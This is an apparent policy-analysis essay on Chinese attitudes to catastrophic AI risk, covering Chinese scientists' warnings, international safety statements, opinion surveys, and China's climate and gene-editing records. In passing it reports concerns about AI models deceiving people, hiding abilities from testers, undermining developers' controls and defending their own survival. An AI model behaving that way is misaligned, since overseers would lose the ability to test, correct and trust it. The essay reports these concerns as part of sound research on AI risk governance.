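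Withholding the weights would be much more informative. If a worried developer did so 30% of the time and an unworried one only 5%, the estimated chance that the developer is worried would rise from 30% to 72%. But an observer would have to be sure that the developer chose to withhold them, which is becoming harder. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a system in which basic models remain free to download, frontier models need a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. By late October 2026, Concordia AI was writing about new Chinese export controls on AI, though it did not expect them to end open-weight releases. A company that withholds its weights under such rules may be worried about catastrophe, or may only be obeying an order meant to protect China's lead.

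A company's actions before it releases a model are better evidence. A developer can't recall weights once they are released, so a worried one should test more thoroughly than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model by training copies to be dangerous in biology and cyberattacks and publishing the results. Zhipu's tests for deception are a step in the same direction. If Zhipu, DeepSeek or Moonshot published such a test and then delayed a release because of the result, that would be better evidence of the company's attitude than all its open releases.

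## What scientists and the public say

Several of China's most eminent AI scientists have spoken more bluntly about catastrophe than the country's executives or officials, and a few have asked for slower development. Their warnings are good evidence of their own beliefs, but there is no adequate survey of Chinese AI researchers, so it is unclear how many of their colleagues agree. Surveys of students and the public suggest that Chinese people are more optimistic about AI than Americans or Germans, but whether they are also less afraid depends on the question asked.

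### Five often-quoted scientists

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng said that if a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Developers now teach models values mainly by having people rate the models' answers, and Zeng expected this to fail with superintelligence. He concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster, according to the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

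This was a call for slower development, the highest of the four levels of concern, in the Party's own newspaper and in Chinese. The opinion is Zeng's, not the leadership's, and China Daily added a disclaimer saying so. But the editors chose the subject and the scientist, so they evidently thought the argument fit to print. Zeng made it easier to publish by praising Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and not asking any Chinese company to change its plans. Zeng did depart from the official language on one point. Officials say that AI must stay under human control, while Zeng hoped that a superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition and altruism.

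Zeng has also been consistent for years. MIRI notes that he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and that he warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. In July 2026, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that this risk had always been present and that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe.

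MIRI reports that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helps lead CnAISDA, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. The remark appears in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Both men signed the October 2025 letter against developing superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zhipu's chief executive also signed it.

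Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, is more cautious about remedies. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke in Washington at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on existential risk. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account from Xue's own institute, all four speakers thought that people could plausibly lose control of advanced AI. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring. He did not ask either country to slow down. Of the five scientists, Xue has the closest ties to the central government, so his proposals may be the best guide to what officials would accept.

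Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote its AI-45° law, which calls for safety to keep pace with capability. In 2025 he proposed grading AGI from L1 to L5, with stricter safety standards at each level. A system at L4 would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou thinks it should be able to reflect on itself as it evolves. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou's laboratory with some of China's best safety research but finds the details less impressive. The laboratory's flagship "safe" model, SafeWork-R1, does not seem to differ fundamentally from models other developers train in the standard way.

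### The joint statements

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes the first meeting, at a country house near Oxford. The participants have met five times and agreed on a statement each time.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main request |
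|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI | Red lines that trigger an immediate shutdown; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Catastrophe or extinction "within our lifetimes" | Cooperation like that which helped to avert nuclear war |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI that matches and then surpasses human intelligence | Treating AI safety as a global public good |
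| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Red lines that outsiders can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Terrorists and criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Tests before release, with delays where necessary |

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the Venice statement the most substantive of the first three. The signatories added in Shanghai that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their developers' controls. Concordia AI took this addition as a sign of greater urgency.

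The London statement differs in being almost entirely about misuse, with loss of control mentioned only in a closing warning. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-enabled attacks from causing society-wide harm") gives the full text in Chinese and English. Misuse was more urgent because the scientists expected people with minimal resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. The focus on misuse does not necessarily mean they had become less worried about loss of control. Misuse is also easier for Beijing and Washington to agree on, since neither wants terrorists to have such tools.

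In London, Yao and Zhang signed a call for governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. A model that crossed a threshold would need testing, and perhaps a delay, before release, and the signatories wanted these requirements written into law. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, so the proposal would burden Chinese companies in particular. These signatures are therefore better evidence of concern than signatures on a general warning.

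The Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction gained standing in China. Others might sign partly for that reason, especially if they are less famous than Yao, who hardly needs the recognition.

The same few people sign most of these documents. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Yao among the signatories in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and he also signed in Shanghai and London. He sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), as do Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou, all in a personal capacity. The five statements, the superintelligence letter and the Singapore report are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence, because Yao was involved in all of them.

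### Scientists who disagree

Some Chinese scholars doubt that the danger exists in the form Zeng describes, including Di and Yang Jianlei, the two critics of the American approach to AI. If they are right, slowing down would delay the benefits of AI to avoid an imaginary risk. LeCun and many other Western scientists hold similar views, so this scepticism is not specific to China.

Others accept the danger but reject delay. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain and improve themselves, and hoped that they would be less narrow-minded than people. Both Huang and Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, but Huang later argued that the right response to risk was to speed up defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a sharp spear. This argument is persuasive about cyberattacks,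 because defenders can use the same AI to find software flaws, but less so about a model that hides its abilities from its testers, who may not know what they need to defend against. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China in the late 1970s, has put present harms first. Before ChatGPT appeared, he worried about biased algorithms and fraud with fake videos, and dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines became about as clever as humans, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones, by which he meant that neural networks behave unpredictably. He has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.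 Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress risks of every kind.

Sceptics are probably more common than published statements suggest, because a researcher who thinks rogue AI is science fiction has little reason to write about it.

### How far they speak for the profession

Wasil and Durgin made the best-known early collection of expert statements from both countries, but their method could not measure how common concern was. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and chose public statements in which prominent people acknowledged extreme risks. They found experts in both countries who worried about AI that improves itself very rapidly or escapes human control, but a search for such statements would turn up some worried experts in any large country. Wasil and Durgin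 say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are, and they call the Chinese scholars who fear an existential catastrophe an influential minority.

Their collection does show that concern reaches beyond the scientists who attend international meetings. In 2020 Fang Binxing, the engineer best known for designing China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight against people and bring disaster. His example shows that someone can favor tight control of information and also worry that people will lose control of AI.

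The closest thing to a survey of the profession is one by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields. About 76% thought "strong AI", a term covering both AGI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. Respondents could believe strong AI was achievable without fearing it, and their forecasts may be out of date because AI has advanced so quickly since the survey.

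Results from elsewhere suggest that AI researchers may well be divided. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI specialists, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those who had never heard of basic ideas from safety research tended to be less worried. The percentages are rough because so few people replied, and they do not measure Chinese opinion. But a similar split among Chinese researchers would not be a sign that they were unusually complacent.

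Research topics are another clue. A reader of *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched CSET's map of the scientific literature and found only eight clusters of AI safety papers in which Chinese authors wrote more than a tenth of the papers. The clusters the reader listed were mainly about protecting models against attack, explaining their outputs and training them safely by trial and error. Researchers can work on these subjects without expecting a catastrophe. Scientific organisations are also much milder in tone than Zeng or Yao. In April 2026, scientific and technological associations issued an initiative calling for AI research to serve human well-being and respect cultural differences, China Daily reported. They described AI's risks only as new challenges for governance.

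The most quoted scientists have better access to officials than their numbers would suggest. Yao joined Hinton's 2025 meeting with the Politburo member Chen Jining. Concordia AI reports that in the same week Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre at the planning commission, praised Zhou's 45° law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. So the idea had reached the part of the government most interested in growth. But officials may have liked it because a company can follow it by speeding up safety research, without slowing anything down.

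### What the surveys asked

On 18–20 April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students, about half from that university and half from Tsinghua. Many of China's future officials and AI developers will come from these two institutions, so the survey is more relevant than most. The researchers recruited students through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan.

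About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. When asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% said it would not and 25.7% said it would. Many evidently thought safety was not guaranteed, but they were not asked what might go wrong, and support for international cooperation is also the official position.

The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. But when asked which of AI's own risks worried them most, more of them put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance. By citing only one of these answers, someone could accurately report either that extinction by AI is the least of elite students' worries or that it is near the top.

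Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany, all chosen because they were easy to reach. Each person judged 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, so each statement received an average of about 13 Chinese and 11 German ratings. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society. But when judging an application's overall value, they weighed its risks about as heavily as its benefits, while the Germans weighed benefits about twice as heavily as risks. The samples are too small to tell us much about either country, but the result shows that people can be optimistic about AI and still take its risks seriously.

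Larger polls also find optimism in China. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 20 countries, in which demographic differences explained attitudes to AI better than national culture did. Men, younger people and the better educated were more positive. None of these results measures fear of catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a small chance of disaster.

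### How the gap changes with the question

The researchers who surveyed the students borrowed several questions from American polls, most of them about a year older. The comparison gives a different answer each time:

| Subject | Chinese students | American adults | More cautious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction | 17% agreed it was possible | 44% called it very or somewhat likely | Americans |
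| Worry about AI in daily life | 49% at most somewhat worried | 72% worried little or not at all | Chinese students |
| A six-month worldwide pause | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against | Americans |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 55–82% for, depending on the poll | Chinese students |
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Last | Last | Neither |

The gap between the American and Chinese figures on extinction depends on which American answers are counted. In a YouGov poll, 17% of Americans called extinction "very likely" and another 27% called it "somewhat likely". The Chinese students instead said how far they agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and 17% agreed or strongly agreed. The gap is 27 percentage points if both American answers are counted, and zero if only "very likely" is counted. Neither comparison is quite right, because the two scales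 measure different things. Another American pollster, Rethink Priorities, also got lower figures than YouGov when it asked about extinction within a fixed number of years.

The samples are also hard to compare. The American polls covered adults in general, while the Chinese survey covered young people at two elite universities, about 60% of them men. The larger share of men made little difference to the result. In the survey, 83% of the men and 76% of the women thought AI would do more good than harm, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have lowered the overall figure from 80% to 79%. Age and education could matter much more, and reweighting cannot correct for groups the survey left out, such as farmers and pensioners. Because young and educated people tend to be more positive about AI, comparing these students with all American adults probably exaggerates the national difference.

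A Chinese poll from the Center for Long-Term AI shows the same sensitivity to wording within one country. Only 27% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but 91% supported mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public services. Either figure quoted alone could mislead readers about how much caution Chinese people want.

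### Self-censorship and optimism

Chinese respondents may also hide their fears. The students logged in to a university forum and gave a WeChat identity to be paid, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. But they named surveillance as the AI risk that concerned them most, which people trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to do. Some may have been thinking of companies or foreign governments. Even so, a student willing to criticise surveillance would probably also have admitted to fearing runaway AI, which is politically much safer.

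Self-censorship is a better explanation for the 85% of students who wanted the government to regulate AI, since disagreeing could look like opposing the government. The researchers found no Chinese poll that asked whether the government should regulate anything else, so there is no baseline. If students would support regulation of most other things at the same rate, the 85% is weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

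General enthusiasm for technology probably explains more of the optimism. According to research cited by Brauner and colleagues, Chinese people are also more accepting than Germans of facial recognition and smart homes, and more supportive of government control of technology. Chinese media coverage of AI is mostly positive. In a 2019 study of Chinese people, those who used media more saw more benefits in AI, but not fewer risks. A 2022 comparison found greater acceptance of AI in a Chinese sample than in a German one, but could not confirm a difference in fear of it.

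## What China's record on climate change can and cannot show

Speeches, rules and surveys show what people in China think about AI risk now, but attitudes can change. Some observers therefore look to China's record on climate change, another danger that crosses borders. China resisted foreign calls for restraint for years and later set itself limits. These observers draw opposite conclusions about AI from this record.

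### The hopeful argument

Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, makes the hopeful case in most detail ("climate-pilled" is internet slang for convinced that climate change is serious). The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese leaders once saw limits on emissions mainly as a foreign demand that threatened growth.
2. They then learned that climate change would hurt China itself.
3. Once they accepted this, they acted, even where no other interest required it.
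4. They now pay little attention to large-scale AI risks, but may act in the same way if they come to see them as a danger to China.

The first step is broadly right, though officials were always milder than some commentators. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, in 1988. Its negotiators accepted that climate change was real but said rich countries had caused most of it and should bear more of the cost. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said developing countries had to put economic growth and people's livelihoods first. Some commentators described a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold China back, much as Chinese state media in 2026 called proposals to slow AI a "Cold War playbook".

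For the second step, Chan points to a 2006 report on a four-year study by twelve government agencies. It found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. Chinese officials could hardly dismiss their own agencies' findings as a foreign trick.

The third step is the hardest to establish. Chan's main argument is that China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about energy security would not try so hard to move away from it. It also would not try to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement.

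Talk of a conspiracy stopped after 2011, when the government made clean technology a central part of its five-year plan. Chan notes that the authorities may have censored the sceptics, so this supports the hopeful argument less than it seems to. The silence is good evidence that the leadership had settled its position, but not that the sceptics had changed their minds.

A simpler version of the argument appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter replying to a user called DMMF doubted that China would rush ahead with AI if America slowed down, because China's leaders already seemed concerned about global catastrophes such as climate change. But concern about one danger doesn't imply concern about another, since a leader can trust climate scientists and still think that rogue AI is science fiction.

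### The doubtful argument

Seaver Wang, in *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China*, doesn't discuss AI safety but supplies most of the premises for the doubtful case:

1. China's most successful climate measures also built industries or reduced its need for imported oil.
2. Where cutting emissions conflicted with growth, growth usually came first.
3. China therefore acts on shared dangers only where action also serves growth.
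4. Slowing AI would not serve growth, so China will not do it.

Wang thinks China's policies are arguably aimed at a world 2–3°C warmer, in which Chinese companies dominate advanced technology. Wang takes large projects to move water north and hold back the desert as a sign that Beijing expects to be able to adapt. Chinese policymakers seem similarly confident about AI, which CNA found they largely regard as governable. But Wang also thinks that neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to find climate change threatening enough to force them to cooperate. The argument is doubtful, and even if it is sound, it does not show that China is unusually indifferent to shared dangers.

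An opinion piece in The Hill puts the doubt more harshly, saying that "China does not honor promises". The article *MAD problem* reports that American diplomats complain that China manipulates dialogue for political gain, and cite its suspension of climate talks in 2022. It also reports that, according to people familiar with the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side refused to discuss safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

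### Promises and results

The main steps since 2009 are below. The motives are judgements, and most steps had more than one.

| Date | What China promised or did | Likely main motives |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Copenhagen summit | Offered to cut carbon intensity to 40–45% below its 2005 level by 2020; resisted a binding cap and outside checks | Saving energy; diplomacy |
| 2013, air pollution plan | Ordered a cut of about 25% in fine-particle pollution around Beijing by 2017; limited coal's share of energy | Smog |
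| 2014, announcement with the United States | CO2 emissions to peak around 2030; about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by then | Smog, diplomacy and climate |
| 2015, Paris Agreement | Carbon intensity 60–65% below its 2005 level by 2030 | Diplomacy and climate |
| 2020, pledges at the UN | Emissions to peak before 2030; carbon neutrality before 2060; 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 | Climate, diplomacy and industrial policy |
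| 2025, new target | Net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | The same, limited by concern for growth |

China's Copenhagen offer was to cut carbon intensity, which is emissions per unit of economic output, so its total emissions could keep rising. An economy that triples in size while its intensity falls by 45% still emits 65% more. The 2035 target was China's first commitment to reduce emissions, as Colleen Howe of Reuters reported.

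China's emissions appear to have peaked in early 2024, some six years before the peak date it gave in 2014. They fell by about 0.3% in 2025, according to *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026). *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that emissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.1% lower than a year earlier, the largest quarterly fall since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. Emissions for the year to date were down 0.5%. Electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales in September, and by October China had more than 2,000 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

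China was also building coal plants at a near-record rate. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that 30 gigawatts of new coal power were added in the first half of the year, the most since 2016, while less than 3 gigawatts were retired. Another 204 gigawatts were under construction. But new plants do not necessarily raise emissions, because each plant may run for fewer hours. Coal-fired generation fell by 3.3% in the third quarter.

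This record contradicts the claim that China always breaks its promises. China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar in 2024, and its emissions will have peaked early unless they rise again. However, a government can easily keep its promises if it promises only what it already expects to happen. A pledge to cut coal use was a harder test. In 2021 Xi said China would "gradually reduce" its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, but the new five-year plans only require consumption to "enter a plateau".

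### Climate, smog, oil or industry

Most of China's famous measures are weak evidence of concern about climate change, because the government had other good reasons to take them.

In January 2013 the American embassy in Beijing recorded 886 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, about 35 times the World Health Organization's daily limit at the time. The government published its air pollution plan that September. Coal use then fell for about three years, partly because heavy industry slowed. A government that rejected climate science would have had the same reasons to clean the air, and filters on power stations can remove much of the soot and sulphur without reducing carbon dioxide.

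Electric vehicles reduce China's dependence on imported oil, which mattered a great deal in 2026, when the crisis in the strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies from the Gulf. Myllyvirta estimates that in the first half of that year, the electric vehicles replaced more oil than Britain uses in six months. Clean technology has also become a huge export business. According to Wang, China makes over 95% of the world's solar wafers and 90% of its battery cells.

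Cases where these aims conflict are more revealing. For example, China makes some chemicals from coal instead of oil, which reduces oil imports but emits a lot of carbon dioxide. The industry's coal use grew by 15% in 2025. Growth slowed to 8% in the second quarter of 2026, which Myllyvirta attributes to the factories having little spare capacity. High coal prices and weak demand held the industry back in the third quarter. None of these constraints was a climate policy, so energy security seems to have taken priority over emissions here.

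The evidence from steel and cement is weaker than Chan suggests. China has policies to cut emissions from both industries, but Myllyvirta attributes the recent fall in those emissions to a contraction in construction.

The pledge to reach carbon neutrality before 2060 is the best evidence that Chinese leaders care about the climate itself, because neither clean air nor independence from foreign oil requires net-zero emissions. Xi made the pledge in September 2020, when the Trump administration was leaving the Paris Agreement, so it was not made in exchange for an American commitment. But most of the cost would fall on later leaders. The official target for 2035 is to cut emissions to 7–10% below their peak, whereas a straight-line decline from 2023 to zero in 2060 would cut them by about a third by 2035.

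Chan is probably right that Chinese leaders believe climate change is a serious danger. But the skeptical argument better explains which measures they chose and how quickly they moved. On the four levels of concern, China has long acknowledged climate change and paid to reduce it, but has shown little sign of accepting slower economic growth to do so.

### What happened when the talks stopped

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing's retaliation included suspending climate cooperation with the United States. China Dialogue reported that planned meetings on methane, forestry and clean energy would not go ahead. Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University told E&E News that China wanted to send a signal that "would actually sting".

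The diplomats are therefore right that China will use talks on a shared danger as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and it could do this with talks on AI. But China kept building clean energy at home after the suspension, adding more than 200 gigawatts of solar power the following year. Scott Moore, quoted in Deccan Herald, pointed out at the time that China and the United States had taken arguably their biggest domestic climate measures while their rivalry was growing. In September 2026 Xi and Trump largely avoided discussing climate and agreed a deal on coal, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). China's emissions still fell that quarter.

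A refusal to talk is weak evidence that China is doing nothing at home. But China could go ahead on clean energy alone because it gained from doing so regardless of what America did. A country that slowed its AI development alone would not have that benefit.

### Six questions for any analogy

A government's record on one danger is a better guide to how it will handle another when the two problems are similar. The six questions below apply to any such comparison, and each "yes" makes action more likely. AI has two columns because testing models and adding safeguards is a very different remedy from slowing development.

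| Question | Cutting emissions | Testing and safeguarding AI | Slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible at home? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Do experts agree? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does the remedy create an industry? | Yes | A small one | No |
| Can others check compliance? | Mostly | Partly | With difficulty |
| Is there time to persuade leaders slowly? | Some | Little | Little |
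| Can a country act alone without losing a strategic lead? | Yes | Mostly | No |

People in China can see droughts, and the smog of 2013 made coal unpopular regardless of what they thought about climate change. They can also see AI fraud and AI agents that disobey instructions, but nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe. The New York Times reports that warnings of one feel remote and Western to many people in China.

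Climate scientists broadly agree on what causes climate change, but AI researchers, in China as elsewhere, are divided about the risk of losing control of AI. A leader who doesn't want to slow AI development can therefore easily find an eminent scientist who agrees.

The most important difference between climate change and AI may be in industry. Countries compete to sell solar panels and batteries, and this rivalry can speed up the response to climate change. In AI they compete mainly to build more capable models, which are the source of the danger. Companies can sell tests, security software and agents that obey instructions, but they can't make money by choosing not to train a model.

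Outsiders can estimate China's emissions from its fuel use and industrial output, even when some official figures are poor. Myllyvirta compared reported figures with other data and found that the reported ones greatly understated how much wind and solar power was going to waste. An AI company can improve its models inside a data centre without leaving a comparable trace. Being able to check matters more for AI because, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

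The climate record is discouraging on speed. Eighteen years passed between the 2006 assessment and the apparent peak in emissions, which nearly doubled over that time. Amodei's worst case is six to twelve months away. Even a much slower version would be hard to keep up with, since *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says AI is already advancing too quickly for most governments. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, says people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from their mistakes.

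Climate action also has the advantage on the last question. A country that replaces coal with solar panels gives up no weapon and may gain a lead in manufacturing. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. A slowdown that bound both countries might suit China better, because China is behind, but only if the slowdown did not lock in the American lead.

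### What carries over to AI

China's stated positions can change within a few years. Its joint announcement with the United States came only five years after its resistance at Copenhagen, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat the "low-carbon conspiracy" as China's permanent view. Present Chinese hostility to slowing AI is therefore good evidence of what Beijing will refuse this year, but much weaker evidence of its position in 2031.

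The climate record also supports Chan's advice to present AI safety as a domestic priority. Foreign pressure had achieved little before Chinese agencies studied the damage from climate change to China. A similar official study of what loss of control over AI could do to Chinese power grids, banks or hospitals would be a strong sign of change.

China's climate record gives no reason to expect it to slow AI development alone, because China never had to make an equivalent sacrifice over emissions. The record gives more reason to expect China to spend on tests and safeguards that make its AI easier to sell. China also changed its mind about climate change gradually, over many years, and a change that slow would be little help if the danger from AI is close.

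The response to smog is the more hopeful precedent for speed. The government went from crisis to national plan in eight months, because the harm was obvious and people in the capital were breathing it. A serious AI accident inside China might have a similar effect. But the government could still clean up the smog after making its plan, whereas people who had lost control of an AI system might not be able to regain it.

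## What China's record on biotechnology can and cannot show

Biotechnology and AI are both new fields that China wants to lead, and a few specialists can do great harm in either. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies, and people who write about AI have drawn opposite lessons from the case.

Some people see germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, as a powerful technology that the world has managed to hold back. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists moratoriums on germline editing among bans that may never end. China fits this account because it jailed the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

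Others see the gene-edited babies as a warning about Chinese science. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued in 2023 that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel cited the babies and the mismanagement of Covid, and Kelley blamed "a loose safety culture" and a habit of hiding disasters. A later report, CNAS (2025), took China's genetic research and control of reproduction as signs of "fundamental differences in moral visions".

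### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist trained in the United States, worked at a university in Shenzhen. *Making sense of it all* quotes the official inquiry, which found that from June 2016 he secretly organised a team that included foreigners, and that from March 2017 he used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. The team edited the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so healthy people took the blood tests in their place.

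He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls on 26 November 2018. *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (Zhai et al., 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment that day and that hundreds more signed their statement within days. The statement called the experiment "a major blow to the image" of Chinese life sciences and unfair to honest researchers (translated in *The trust game*, Braun and Meacham, 2019). The signatories were partly defending their own reputations, but they would hardly have expected such an experiment to damage those reputations if Chinese scientists generally approved of it.

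He Jiankui's experiment broke existing Chinese rules. In 2003, doctors reported a pregnancy in China from an embryo whose nuclear material they had transferred. The health ministry quickly banned the technique in infertility treatment, along with gene editing, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* names four sets of rules and guidelines that He violated, but says they had little legal force. Neither the university nor the hospital involved had reviewed or supervised the work effectively.

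In December 2018, the Library of Congress examined the possible penalties in China for creating gene-edited babies. Doing so was not a specific crime. The 2003 ethics guidelines set no penalties, and a medical institution that broke the rules on assisted reproduction faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300.

Prosecutors therefore relied on a law against practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The court also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that the trial was secret and that he received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

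In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists*, Chinese specialists pointed out that several of the offences the court listed were not illegal under civil or criminal law, but praised the court for trying to fill the gap. The court's sentence is good evidence that the state wanted to punish the experiment, but it also shows how poorly the law covered such experiments, and a licensed doctor might have been harder to convict.

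### A quick ban and a slow regulation

| Adopted | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Civil Code | Requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest |
| October 2020 | Biosecurity Law | Sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier kinds |
| December 2020 | Criminal law amendment | Sets a prison term of up to seven years for implanting edited or cloned human embryos |
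| July 2024 | Ethics guidelines | Advise against clinical germline editing for now |
| September 2025 | State Council regulation, in force since May 2026 | Sets national rules and heavy fines for clinical research on new biomedical techniques |

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) say in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* that the scandal over gene-edited babies accelerated Chinese legislation. The criminal law amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, 27 months after the babies were announced, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. It is narrower than some summaries suggest. It prohibits implanting an edited embryo, according to the text in Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, but scientists may still edit embryos in a laboratory if they follow the research rules. The Biosecurity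 Law is weaker evidence of the scandal's effect, because it also covers epidemics, laboratories and bioterrorism, and the legislature passed it during the Covid pandemic.

The general rules for new treatments took much longer. Zhai and colleagues were already discussing a draft in 2019, but the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) did not take effect until seven and a half years after the twins' birth. A hospital that carries out prohibited research now faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if it made a large profit, and those responsible can be banned from such research for life.

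The speeds probably differed because hardly anyone in China had money invested in gene-edited babies, while many companies and hospitals had an interest in new cell and gene therapies. Under Article 4 of the regulation, the state is to promote and support such treatments. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025) calls the regulation both a "powerful engine" and a "sensitive brake".

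The ban on edited babies may not be permanent either. BioNews reports that the 2024 guidelines were meant to be prudent while leaving "an opening" for future clinical research on germline editing. The 2025 regulation defines clinical research to include work on embryos that doctors later implant, and it requires hospitals to keep records permanently when research involves offspring. These clauses do not legalise gene-edited babies, but China would already have some of the procedures it needed if it lifted the ban.

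### A death in Shanghai

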